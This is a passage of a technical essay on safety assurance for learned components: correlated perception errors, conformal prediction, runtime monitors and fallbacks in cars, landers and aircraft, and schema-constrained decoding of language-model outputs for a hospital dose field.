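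Both detectors find a sign in 95% of frames. A real detector lies somewhere between them, and the per-frame rate does not show where. Multiplying per-frame rates is correct only for detector A, whose errors are independent.

*The missing link* works through a full example with a lidar-based detector and a stopped car ahead. The tracking software forgets a car after nine consecutive misses, and in the worst case another five frames without braking lead to a collision. A crash therefore takes at least 14 misses, and the longest approach lasts 55 frames. In uncrowded test scenes, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of frames, or at most 6.7% after allowing for sampling error. If misses are independent, the probability of 14 or more in 55 frames is

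Σ C(55, *k*) × 0.067ᵏ × 0.933⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 14 to 55

which is about 1 in 87,000. Including crowded scenes, where the allowance for error is larger, the result is about 1 in 10,000 approaches.

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that independence is unrealistic for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. If the detector never recognises one stopped car in 1,000, the risk is at least 1 in 1,000 approaches, ten times the risk they calculated. Yet those cars would add only about 0.1 percentage points to the miss rate per frame, which is less than the sampling error.

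The assumption of independence can also cause errors inside the car's own software. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) describes a detector that lost another car for three time steps, probably because that car was distant and its black paint absorbed the laser light, and then found it again. Suppose a tracker starts with a 99.9% probability that the other car exists and uses a 5% chance of a miss at each step. If it treats the misses as independent, three in a row reduce the probability to 11%. If it allows for misses that persist, the probability falls only to 87.5%.

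The harm from a run of missed detections depends on the receiver. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) describes simulations of a self-driving car with artificial perception errors. When the car followed another vehicle, raising the detection rate above about 75% of frames prevented no further collisions. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect.

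Frequent short errors, harmless in the earlier situation, were dangerous when a pedestrian jaywalked. The car detected the pedestrian in every frame, but the simulation often made it treat the pedestrian as a new object. When this happened in about half of the frames, the software could not estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake.

When errors tend to occur together, multiplying success rates underestimates how often two tasks both succeed. Suppose a detector identifies the type of sign correctly 95% of the time and its position correctly 95% of the time. If these successes were independent, both would be right in 90.25% of cases. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that distance, poor image quality and partly hidden objects make both tasks harder at once. The errors then tend to coincide, so both answers are right more than 90.25% of the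 time. If the system instead relies on at least one success in many attempts, multiplying the failure rates gives an optimistic estimate, because the attempts tend to fail together.

Correlated errors can also pass a plausibility check on a single image. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) compares the runway corners found by a network with the runway's known geometry. If all the corner errors are perfectly correlated, the corners can fit that geometry exactly and still be in the wrong place. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) extends the method with probabilistic bounds on the aircraft's position error that remain valid when the check misses a fault.

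### From a safety objective to a miss rate

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives a requirement for the network from an acceptable risk. The example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. The network processes 12 images in the time available, and the software confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six.

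If misses are independent and the network misses the sign in 10% of images, the probability of seven or more misses in 12 images is about 5 in 100,000. This meets the objective with some margin, and Pai sets 10% as the highest permitted miss rate per image.

Pai concedes that successive images of a sign are correlated, and argues that the independence assumption is acceptable for setting requirements but not for verifying them. The restriction on verification is essential because a network that missed the same 10% of signs in every image would meet the per-image requirement but miss 1,000 signs in 10,000, which is 500 times the permitted number. The per-image requirement is a useful development target, but the safety case also requires a test of whole approaches. By the rule of three, the team would need 15,000 separate approaches without a missed sign to support the objective with 95% confidence.

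The rest of the system can also limit how much a better detector improves safety. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) simulates cars whose driving software fails once per million correctly detected hazards and, in some experiments, once per thousand perception failures. If perception failed for one hazard in 10,000, those failures would lead to only one accident per 10 million hazards, a tenth as many as follow correct detections. This result depends on perception failures being that rare, and a rate calculated by assuming that frames are independent is weak evidence that they are.

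### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into an interval around each new prediction. For the stop-sign detector's position estimates, it works as follows:

1. Measure the position error for *n* signs that the team did not use for training.
2. Sort the errors and take the one in position (1 - α)(*n* + 1), rounded up, where α is the permitted failure rate. Call this error *q*.
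3. For each new sign, draw a circle of radius *q* around the predicted position.

If the new sign and the *n* measured ones are exchangeable, the same ranking argument as for input limits gives

P(true position lies in the circle) ≥ 1 - α

With 999 signs and α = 0.1, *q* is the 900th smallest error. If *q* is 0.8 metres, a circle of that radius will contain the true position with a probability of at least 90%. This probability is called coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues emphasise that the method makes no assumptions about the model, so it also works with a poor detector, although the circle will be larger.

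Zouzou and colleagues used the method to enlarge the boxes around runways, dividing the permitted failure rate equally among the four sides. They aimed for 70% coverage and achieved 74% to 77%. On average, the boxes grew by 7 to 12 pixels on each side, depending on the model and method. The score that counts only complete runways rose from about 1% to between 53% and 57%.

This is a large improvement, but a 70% target still allows three runways in ten to extend beyond the box. A stricter target needs more data, because α cannot be smaller than 1/(*n* + 1) for a single error. A failure rate of one in a million would require at least 999,999 separate signs.

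### Coverage in particular situations

The coverage guarantee is an average over all the situations in which the component operates. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) gives the example of a disease that is easy to diagnose in 90% of patients and hard in the other 10%. A method can reach 90% coverage by including the correct diagnosis in its predictions for every easy case, even if it misses every hard case, where doctors most need a measure of uncertainty.

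Engineers would prefer a guarantee for each situation. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that an exact guarantee of this kind is impossible without assumptions about the distribution of the data. A particular combination of light, distance and damage may never occur twice, so the measured errors contain no example of it and cannot rule out a much larger error there. The only safe interval would be one wide enough to cover almost any error, which would make it useless.

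A workable compromise is to guarantee coverage for groups, as *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes. The team could calculate one value of *q* for clear weather and another for fog, but each group needs its own data. Coverage of 99.9% in each of Hawkins's 1,728 combinations of conditions would require at least 999 signs per combination, or about 1.7 million in total if all the combinations can occur. The car also has to identify which group it is in, and the guarantee is still an average within each group.

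Suppose the car compares each detected sign's position with a map and slows down if the two differ by more than 1.2 metres. In a test, the detector places 99% of signs within that distance, and the team proposes to drop the comparison in fog, where it often slows the car unnecessarily. If 5% of the signs in the test were in fog, the detector could have misplaced one in five of the signs in fog and still reached 99% overall. The team would need to measure the error rate on signs in fog alone before removing the check.

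## Checking at run time instead of assuming

A team without enough data on signs in fog can keep the check and have the car detect fog at run time. A runtime monitor tracks inputs, internal values or outputs during operation and triggers a fallback, such as slowing down or switching to a simpler controller.

With a monitor, the team can claim that each input either lies in the assumed domain or triggers the monitor early enough for the fallback to keep the system safe. The team no longer has to predict that every input will lie in the domain, but the safety case must include evidence about how often the monitor misses an input outside the domain, how often it raises a false alarm, and what the fallback does in both cases.

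### Where a monitor can look

Dario and colleagues sort monitors by the threat they address. An operational design domain (ODD) monitor compares measured conditions with the limits of that domain. It applies written rules, so engineers can verify it like other conventional software, but it often needs its own sensors. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) gives such limits for an automated parking system, with light in lux, rain in centimetres per hour and fog as visibility in metres. A car could measure all of these without interpreting a camera image.

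An out-of-distribution monitor compares the input with the training data. A model-scope monitor checks for signs that the network is making an error, such as low confidence, disagreement between several networks, a predicted box with an impossible shape, or a runway that vanishes for a single frame. Only a model-scope monitor can react to errors on ordinary inputs, but it cannot work until the network has at least partly processed the input.

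According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, EASA's guidance lists the model's input, output and internal representation of the situation as targets for monitoring.

### A detector of unfamiliar images, step by step

Most detectors of unfamiliar inputs calculate a score, compare it with a threshold and act on the result. Dario and colleagues use a simple one that would also suit the stop-sign detector:

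1. For every training image, calculate four properties: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges.
2. Fit a curve to the distribution of each property.
3. Set thresholds that cut off the most extreme values, for example the lowest 1% and the highest 1%.
4. In service, calculate the same four properties for each new image before the network receives it.
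5. If any property lies outside its range, reject the image and trigger the fallback.

Suppose the monitor scores the amount of edges in an image from 0 to 1, with a lower threshold of 0.07. Fog blurs outlines, so a foggy image might score 0.04, and the monitor would reject it. The photograph of a kitchen would probably pass this check too.

The detector summarizes each image by four properties and checks that each property is within a set range. Each range excludes 2% of the training images, so the four together exclude up to 8%. Even if the road looks just like the training data, the detector could reject up to 2,880 images an hour in a car that takes 10 a second.

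More elaborate detectors differ mainly in the score they use. One popular score is the highest softmax value, on the theory that a network is less confident about unfamiliar inputs. Another is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the network's internal values lie from the centre of the nearest class, relative to the spread of the training examples.

### Three monitors on a landing aircraft

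Dario and colleagues tested the four-property detector as one of three monitors for a network that finds the runway. They trained the network, a small object detector called YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway or reported a false one. A predicted box counted as correct only if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the total area the two covered together. By this strict standard, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images.

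The monitors worked in series. A rule checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the six limits of the landing cone, and the four-property detector checked the image. After the network ran, a box monitor checked the values in the network's last layer before the output. To build this monitor, the team collected those values for correct detections in the training images, sorted them into groups and recorded the range of each group. The monitor rejected any detection whose values lay outside every group's range.

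The table gives the results as percentages of all test images. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how often the network was wrong on the images that passed.

| Monitors | Errors rejected | Errors accepted | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Landing cone | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
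| Internal values | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

Together the monitors rejected 41% of all images and almost half of the errors. Rejecting the same share of images at random would have removed about 41% of the errors. An aircraft that relied on the accepted images would still have received a wrong result 17.7% of the time.

The box monitor was the most selective, since the network was wrong on 38% of the images the monitor rejected. The figure for the image properties was just over 21%, hardly better than chance. The landing cone did little better, but it is meant to keep the aircraft within the conditions for which the team has evidence, whether or not the network is correct outside them.

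The second experiment used copies of the test images that the team had altered with fog, noise, extra brightness or one of two kinds of blur, at three strengths. Under light noise, the four-property detector caught every error, but only because it rejected 99.8% of the images. Under a medium "frosted" blur, the network was wrong on 38.6% of the images, yet the detector rejected about as many images as it had without blur and missed most of the errors. Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of the images, and the box monitor caught only about one in 17 of those errors, perhaps because the noise disturbed the same internal values that the monitor reads.

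Dario and colleagues accept a high rejection rate for corrupted images because such images are rare in practice. But for the monitors as a whole, they conclude that the system would be available too little of the time for safety-critical use.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Better detectors of unfamiliar inputs would help, but even a perfect one would miss some errors. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* describes a test of a simulated perfect detector, which used the known labels to flag every unfamiliar image and no familiar one. The test covered 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two kinds of network. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, because the network also made errors on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or manipulated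 by an attacker.

The perfect detector also rejected many images that the network classified correctly. In one example, doubling the brightness reduced a network's accuracy from 94% to 80%. A detector that treats all the brightened images as unfamiliar discards four correct answers for every wrong one.

A perfect detector may not be possible either. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues studied when an algorithm trained only on familiar data can learn to recognise unfamiliar data. They call the task learnable if, for every distribution under consideration, the algorithm's expected error approaches the best achievable error as the training data grow. They proved that the task is not learnable in general, mainly because familiar and unfamiliar data can overlap.

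As an invented example, suppose 10% of familiar images and 50% of unfamiliar ones look grey and blurred, and nothing distinguishes the two groups. If a share *p* of all inputs is unfamiliar, the detector's error rate on these images is

- 0.5*p* if it accepts them all, and
- 0.1(1 - *p*) if it rejects them all.

Accepting is better when *p* is below 1/6, and rejecting is better above that. The training data contain no unfamiliar images, so the algorithm cannot determine *p* or which choice is right.

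Fang and colleagues also proved that the task can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar data do not overlap, if the detector must work for every possible kind of unfamiliar data. Under those conditions, ordinary fully connected networks can learn the task only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital images are a finite set, but the result guarantees success only as the amount of data grows without limit, and even a small camera image has more possible versions than any data set could cover. The theory is more encouraging when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both subject and style. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the results to detectors that only rank inputs by familiarity, without a threshold. Both papers advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

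In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) consider these results too pessimistic because detection works reasonably well in practice. They show that several of the negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, which roughly means that the amount of data needed may differ from case to case. A team making a safety case would still have to show how much data its own application needs.

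*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the scores these methods use do not establish whether an input came from a different source. Scores based on internal values measure whether those values are unusual, and scores based on confidence measure whether the network is unsure which label to choose. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs does not need to learn what an aeroplane looks like, so it may confidently label one a cat if the aeroplane shares the few features that separate cats from dogs.

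They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance ranked a random dog image as less familiar than a random image of the kinds it was trained on only 54% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. They also tested confidence scores on 14 larger image classifiers. Thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

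The usual remedies did not solve the problem. Larger networks learned more distinguishing features, but slowly. Training a network to be unsure about a collection of outliers made it better at detecting most new kinds of object, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%. Adding an "anything else" class worked only when the unfamiliar examples used in training resembled the unfamiliar inputs that came later.

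The two critiques partly conflict. Li and colleagues count it as a fault when a confidence score flags a familiar but ambiguous image. In a car, that alarm may be useful, because the network is more likely to be wrong about ambiguous images. But a confident error on an unfamiliar image is a failure by either standard. A safety case should therefore measure how many wrong outputs a monitor catches, using tests that include unfamiliar inputs.

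### Mostly false alarms

A monitor can have impressive error rates and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a component receives 36,000 inputs an hour and 1 in 10,000 lies outside its domain. The monitor catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In an average hour:

- 3.6 inputs lie outside the domain.
- The monitor catches 3.6 × 0.95 ≈ 3.4 of them.
- It misses 3.6 × 0.05 = 0.18, or one every five and a half hours.
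- It raises 35,996 × 0.01 ≈ 360 false alarms.

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is genuine, and a false one occurs every ten seconds on average. If each alarm triggered hard braking, the monitor would be more dangerous than the inputs it was meant to detect.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more inputs from outside the domain. If the scores of inputs inside and outside the domain follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold with only 1 false alarm in 10,000 inputs would catch about 60% of the outside inputs instead of 95%. False alarms would fall to 3.6 an hour, but the monitor would miss an outside input about every 42 minutes.

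Another remedy is to act only after several alarms in a row. Successive camera frames are alike, so a shadow that causes one false alarm will probably cause several. Runs of three false alarms will therefore probably be more common than if false alarms were independent, when one would start about once in a million inputs, or every 28 hours. Waiting for two more frames at 10 frames a second also takes 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 30 metres per second travels 6 metres.

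The misses limit how much a safety case can claim for the monitor. Catching 95% of outside inputs makes unflagged ones 20 times as rare, which is useful, but it cannot reduce a rate of 3.6 an hour to one in a billion hours. The 95% figure comes from tests on particular kinds of unusual input and may not hold for kinds that nobody thought to test.

### A guard that rejected a correct reading

Run-time monitors also depend on assumptions about what is normal. The Japanese company ispace lost its Hakuto-R lunar lander in April 2023 because one of the lander's monitors rejected a correct measurement.

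The lander began its descent from about 100 kilometres, and everything went as expected until shortly before the planned touchdown. As ispace (2023) explains, the altitude reading rose sharply when the lander crossed a cliff about 3 kilometres high, which turned out to be the rim of a crater. The sensor was working correctly. But the onboard software compared each reading with its own estimate of the altitude and rejected readings that differed too much, so that a faulty sensor could not destabilise the lander. In simplified form, the guard worked like this:

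```
if abs(measured_altitude - estimated_altitude) > limit:
    ignore_altitude_sensor()      # from now on
```

The software classified the sensor as failed and stopped using it. According to Space.com's *Private Japanese moon lander crashed after being confused by a crater*, the software relied instead on the altitude calculated for that point in the mission. The lander slowed to less than 1 metre per second, as planned for touchdown, and estimated its altitude as zero when it was about 5 kilometres up. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then fell.

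The guard depended on an unstated assumption that no terrain on the route would make the altitude change by more than the limit. A change of route made this assumption false, as on Ariane 5. ispace changed the landing site after completing the critical design review in February 2021, and found that its simulations had not adequately represented the terrain along the new route.

The response made the mistake permanent because the guard did not keep comparing the rejected readings with each other. Had it done so, it might have detected that they remained consistent after the jump, as they would over real ground. The software could also have checked its altitude estimate, since a lander at altitude zero cannot keep descending.

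The same problem can arise in the brake network's input filter. Engineers might set the filter to reject any sudden change of more than 30 metres in the gap to the car ahead, because the radar sometimes produces false readings. But when another car cuts in 20 metres ahead, the gap drops just as suddenly, and the filter discards a correct reading that is critical for braking.

A guard's limits can also be learned, and then they need the same scrutiny as any other learned component. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance used decision trees to refine the limits of their parking system from simulated drives. If the fog variable in the resulting rules is visibility in metres, as in their list of limits, one pair of rules for fast driving in heavy rain is backwards, permitting operation when visibility is below about 2,600 metres and forbidding it when visibility is better.

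### When stopping is unsafe

Many fallbacks rely on the assumption that a stationary system is safe. The parking system's main safety requirement, for example, is that the car must not collide with pedestrians unless its speed is zero. The assumption is reasonable in a car park, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new hazard, and an aircraft cannot stop in flight. Ariane 5's exception handler relied on a different assumption. It shut down a working unit on the basis that a healthy spare would take over.

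A common alternative is to switch to a simpler controller that engineers can verify. For the brake network, this might be a conventional program that reads the gap from the radar and calculates the braking needed to stop in time. The monitor must switch while the simpler controller can still prevent a collision. If switching takes half a second and the car brakes at 5 m/s², then from speed *v* it needs

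0.5*v* + *v*²/10 metres

to stop. At 30 metres per second that is 105 metres. If the radar reliably detects a stationary car only from 80 metres, the simple controller is no safe fallback at that speed, and the car should not exceed about 26 metres per second while it depends on it.

The best response to a rejected image also changes during a manoeuvre. The landing cone extends from 3 nautical miles to 0.08 nautical miles before the runway. At 70 metres per second, an aircraft at the far end is 79 seconds from the runway, which is enough time to wait for better images or use another navigation system. At the near end it has about 2 seconds, so it may have to continue on its last reliable position or climb away, and the safety case has to show which is safer.

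Graded responses make false alarms easier to tolerate. After one rejected frame, the car could ignore that frame and continue with the objects it is already tracking. If the alarms persist, it could slow down and leave a larger gap, then hand over to the simple controller, and finally stop somewhere out of traffic. Nuclear power stations use a similar graded approach. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes an operational control system, a limitation system that keeps the plant running within a safe envelope, and a separate shutdown system. The shutdown system provides the safety guarantee, and the limitation system makes an expensive emergency shutdown less likely.

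The layers have to be designed together. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a car's main software may plan a manoeuvre that is safe but would trigger the emergency brake. The software must then choose another manoeuvre, even if it is worse in other respects.

### Guarding learned parts with simpler ones

Bloomfield and Rushby base a whole approach to safety, which they call the dependability perspective, on this kind of layering. They summarise its aim as the safe use of AI rather than safe AI (*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, 2025). They argue that testing alone cannot support very low failure rates. After *n* hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another *n* hours without one is about even. Engineers of conventional systems supplement tests with a thorough understanding of the design, but nobody yet understands large neural networks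 well enough to do this. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the safety argument should place as little trust as possible in the learned part and rely on simpler components that check it and can overrule it.

A clear example is a drone with a learned controller that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain volume of air. A conventional navigation system can check the drone's position, and a conventional guidance system can take over at the boundary. The safety argument then holds however badly the learned controller performs. Sometimes a change to the product makes such a guard possible. For instance, an autonomous shuttle bus on its own fenced track does not need to recognise cyclists.

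Bloomfield and Rushby concede that this approach has a difficulty on ordinary roads. A guard can use simple physics to check whether a planned manoeuvre would cause a collision, but it needs the positions of other road users. If these come from the same learned perception system that the main software uses, the guard's calculation will omit any pedestrian the system fails to detect.

A guard with its own conventional sensors avoids this but detects much less. It might brake for any large object ahead. Bloomfield and Rushby note that forward collisions are only one hazard among many, and cite a study that sorted human drivers' accidents into 37 categories. Tests by the American Automobile Association found that current automatic emergency braking had some effect against rear-end collisions and none against sideways collisions at junctions. Such a guard may also brake hard for an empty cardboard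 box. Engineers thus have to choose between guards that they can verify but that intervene crudely, and guards that work more smoothly but use learned perception themselves.

They propose diversity as one way to ease this choice. A second perception system with different sensors, software or training data may detect what the main one misses. It can also have an easier task. The main system has to distinguish a cyclist from a parked motorcycle to predict what each will do, while the second could treat both as objects and keep the car well away from them.

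The benefit of diversity is hard to measure. If two systems each fail in 1 case in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both fail in 1 in 100 million. But if 1 case in 100,000 is so difficult that both fail on it, they fail together 1,000 times as often. Bloomfield and Rushby mention an accident in San Francisco in which a human driver hit a pedestrian, who was thrown under a self-driving Cruise taxi and dragged for several yards. They doubt that any test set would have included such an event. Two systems trained on different data could both have been unprepared for it.

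Combining the systems can also introduce faults. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and classified the pedestrian as a vehicle. The lidar, which measures distance with laser light, then alternated between "vehicle" and "other", and later switched to "bicycle", "unknown" and "bicycle" again. As the labels changed, the tracking software never established where the pedestrian was going, and the car failed to respond despite several seconds of detection. Similarly, the simulated car could not estimate a pedestrian's speed because it kept treating the pedestrian as a new object.

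Bloomfield and Rushby therefore rest only part of the argument on diversity. They use diverse learned systems to keep the car out of dangerous situations most of the time, and a conventional backup to provide the guarantee. A learned safety system that detects an unidentified object far ahead can change lanes early, so the backup rarely has to brake hard.

Bloomfield and Rushby also propose narrow sub-domains, or micro-ODDs, each with its own backup. In dense traffic, a forward radar with emergency braking may be enough. On a motorway, a backup that looks further ahead and reduces speed would be less abrupt. Each backup has an easier task than one that must work everywhere, so it should be easier to verify. But the car also needs a detector that recognises the current sub-domain and selects the matching backup. If it selects the motorway backup in a traffic jam, the car has the wrong protection.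 They think this detector could be simple enough to verify, perhaps without AI, but they have not built one.

### Assuring the learned part itself

The opposing approach, which Bloomfield and Rushby call the trustworthiness perspective, is to seek evidence about the learned component itself through careful training, testing, proofs or an examination of how it works. A recent example, the mechanistic interpretability study of a landing system, argues that tests on a finite set of images cannot distinguish a network that has learned the shape of a runway from one that relies on accidental features of the images.

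Researchers trained a network to find the corners of runways in images from two simulators and two satellite sources. They then broke down its internal values into 512 recurring patterns. They classed the patterns that behaved alike in images from all four sources as content, such as runway edges and markings, and the rest as style, such as haze or colour. The part of the network that calculates the corner positions gave almost all of its weight to the content patterns.

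The study's monitor uses 34 of the 512 patterns to judge whether the network has found enough of a runway for its answer to be trusted. On an artificial test set, it ranked a random bad input above a random good one 96% of the time. A monitor with this ranking score can still miss many bad inputs. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that raises false alarms on 1% of good inputs would catch only about 56% of bad ones. The monitor in the alarm calculation, which catches 95% of bad inputs and still produces mostly false alarms, would need a ranking score of about 99.8%.

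The study presents its tests as necessary conditions, not as a full explanation of the network. A network that relied on haze would fail them, but one that passes may still be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise see real progress in linking groups of artificial neurons to concepts, but far less than assurance requires. They accept that practical systems will lie between the two perspectives. A monitor of internal values can fit into their scheme as a layer that reduces the demands on the backup.

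The dependability perspective has the stronger case for the brake network, because a radar and a short formula can check the command in the most dangerous situation, a slow or stationary vehicle ahead, and engineers can verify both by conventional means. The stop-sign detector has no such backup. When it misses a sign, the likely accident is a sideways collision at a junction, and automatic emergency braking had no effect on collisions of that type. A map of known stop signs would catch many misses without any learned perception, but not at a junction where the sign went up last week, so the safety argument there depends on how well the detector works.

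## Language models: unrestricted input and outputs in a fixed format

The stop-sign detector at least receives every image from the same camera, whereas a language model, a neural network that writes text one piece at a time, accepts any text. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) lists extracting structured records from documents among the most common uses of such models. For example, a hospital might use one to read letters from other clinics and send each patient's daily dose of a drug, in milligrams, to the pharmacy's ordering program.

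### Any text is a valid input

A language model's input has almost no syntactic limits other than length and encoding. Models read text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or a few characters. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and room for 100,000 of them has about 10⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible full-length inputs, and it will produce an answer to any of them.

The semantic domain depends on who writes the text. The hospital's developers write the prompt (the instructions that accompany each letter), but doctors elsewhere write the letters. A letter may give the dose in micrograms, mention an old dose beside the new one, or contain no dose. The model receives the prompt and the letter as one stream of text, so a sentence in the letter can change what the component does. If one clinic adopts a new template, thousands of letters change on the same day, so past letters are weak evidence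 about future ones.

A filter would have to interpret each letter's meaning to enforce an input domain such as "letters that state one current dose in milligrams", so engineers have good reason to look for an output bound that holds for any text.

### How constrained decoding works

The ordering program needs an answer like `{"dose_mg": 50}` rather than a paragraph of prose. This example is in JSON, a common text format for data. A JSON schema lists the fields an answer must have and the values each may hold. Asking for this format in the prompt makes it likely, but constrained decoding enforces it by removing options that would break the format as the model writes.

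As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, the software first compiles the schema into a state machine and lists, for each state, which tokens may come next. The model then writes the answer in a loop, which *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) gives as a short algorithm:

1. The software updates its state from the text so far.
2. It marks each token as allowed or forbidden. A token is allowed only if at least one valid answer begins with the text so far followed by that token.
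3. The model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary.
4. The software sets the scores of all forbidden tokens to minus infinity, so softmax gives them a probability of 0.
5. The program picks one of the remaining tokens and adds it to the text, or stops if the token is the end marker.

After every step, the text can still be completed into a valid answer, and the model can output the end marker only when the answer is complete. Any answer that reaches the end marker therefore satisfies the schema, whatever the letter contains.

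Speed used to be an objection to constrained decoding. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports 5 to 32 milliseconds of extra work per token. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) presents a method that computes the masks for JSON up to 30 times faster than earlier tools, and models run almost as fast with it as without constraints.

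### Exceptions to the guarantee

*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers completed answers, but not whether the model finishes or the content is right. Services usually cap the length of an answer. If the cap falls after the first digit of the dose, the receiver gets `{"dose_mg": 5` instead of `{"dose_mg": 50}`. A strict program rejects the incomplete JSON, but one that repairs it by adding the missing brace reads a dose of 5.

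A model may also refuse a request. Some services return the refusal outside the requested format, so the receiver needs code to handle it. If the mask stays on, the model cannot refuse in ordinary words and has to put something in the dose field.

Software for constrained decoding may support only part of the schema language. If it enforces "whole number" but ignores the upper limit, it can let through a dose of 5,000 that exceeds the limit. *JSONSchemaBench* tests six such programs on about 10,000 real schemas, partly to measure how many each one can handle.

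The mask can also block tool calls. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) notes that while a schema is active, a model cannot write anything outside it, including the tags some systems use to call tools. A model that would have looked up the patient's record then has to answer without it.

The ordering program therefore still has to handle incomplete answers and refusals. It can drop its range check only if the team has confirmed that the software enforces the limits.

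### A dose field from 0 to 500

Suppose the schema limits the dose to whole numbers from 0 to 500, and each token is a single digit. The mask then works as follows:

| Digits so far | Allowed next |
|---|---|
| None | 0 to 9 |
| 0 | End of number |
| 1 to 9 | 0 to 9, or end of number |
| 10 to 49 | 0 to 9, or end of number |
| 50 | 0, or end of number |
| 51 to 99 | End of number |
| 100 to 500 | End of number |

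If the right dose is 50, the model has to end the number after two digits. One wrong token makes it 500, ten times the right dose, and the schema accepts both. The output premise holds, but the tolerance premise fails unless the pharmacy can safely dispense any dose up to 500.

The mask can hide an error that a range check would have caught. Suppose a letter prescribes 5,000 micrograms, which is 5 milligrams, and the model copies the number without converting it. Without the mask, the model would write 5000 and the range check would reject it. The mask forces the number to end after 500, so the pharmacy receives an order for 100 times the right dose. Clamping the number afterwards would also give 500. A safer schema would allow larger numbers and leave the limit to a range check that reports a fault.

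If the drug's maximum dose is 1 milligram per kilogram and the patient weighs 70 kilograms, a plausibility check in the ordering program can reject any dose over 70 milligrams. The check would catch an erroneous dose of 500 milligrams, but not a dose of 60 milligrams when the correct dose was 50.

### Valid answers with wrong content

Singh and colleagues tested 21 models on questions about Wikipedia passages, scanned pages and recorded meetings. The models received all three as text, so errors in reading images or recognizing speech had little effect on the results. In the main test, the prompt included the output schema, but the schema was not enforced. For each source, the table shows the model that got the most values correct.

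| Source | Model | Answers that satisfied the schema | Values exactly right | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| Scanned pages | Gemma-4-31B | 99.5% | 67.2% | 83.7% |
| Meetings | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% | 46.4% |

On the Wikipedia passages, 99.97% of GPT-5.4's answers satisfied the schema, but fewer than half were right in every field. In one of the meeting transcripts, the target market for a product was people aged 15 to 35, but a model returned "25 to 35", an error that no schema could detect.

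The scoring is strict enough to mark "United States" wrong when the expected answer is "American". It also marks a correct list wrong if the items are in a different order, which probably explains part of the low figure for meetings. Singh and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, and newer models have since appeared. The comparison includes a model from their own company, but the gap between valid and correct answers appears for all 21 models.

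When the meeting test was repeated on three models with the provider enforcing the schema, the share of correct values changed by only -0.7 to +3.3 percentage points. Between 4% and 19% of answers still failed the schema check, and GPT-5.4 failed more often than it had without enforcement. Some of these failures may be due to the limit of 2,048 tokens per answer, and others to unsupported schema features.

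*Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026) also found likely errors in answers that satisfied their schemas, mostly in data extraction and compliance questions, and far fewer in summaries. Automatic scoring flagged these errors, but people had not yet confirmed them. The paper cites work by Ray (2026) in which strict schemas could raise the share of answers that fit the schema but are wrong.

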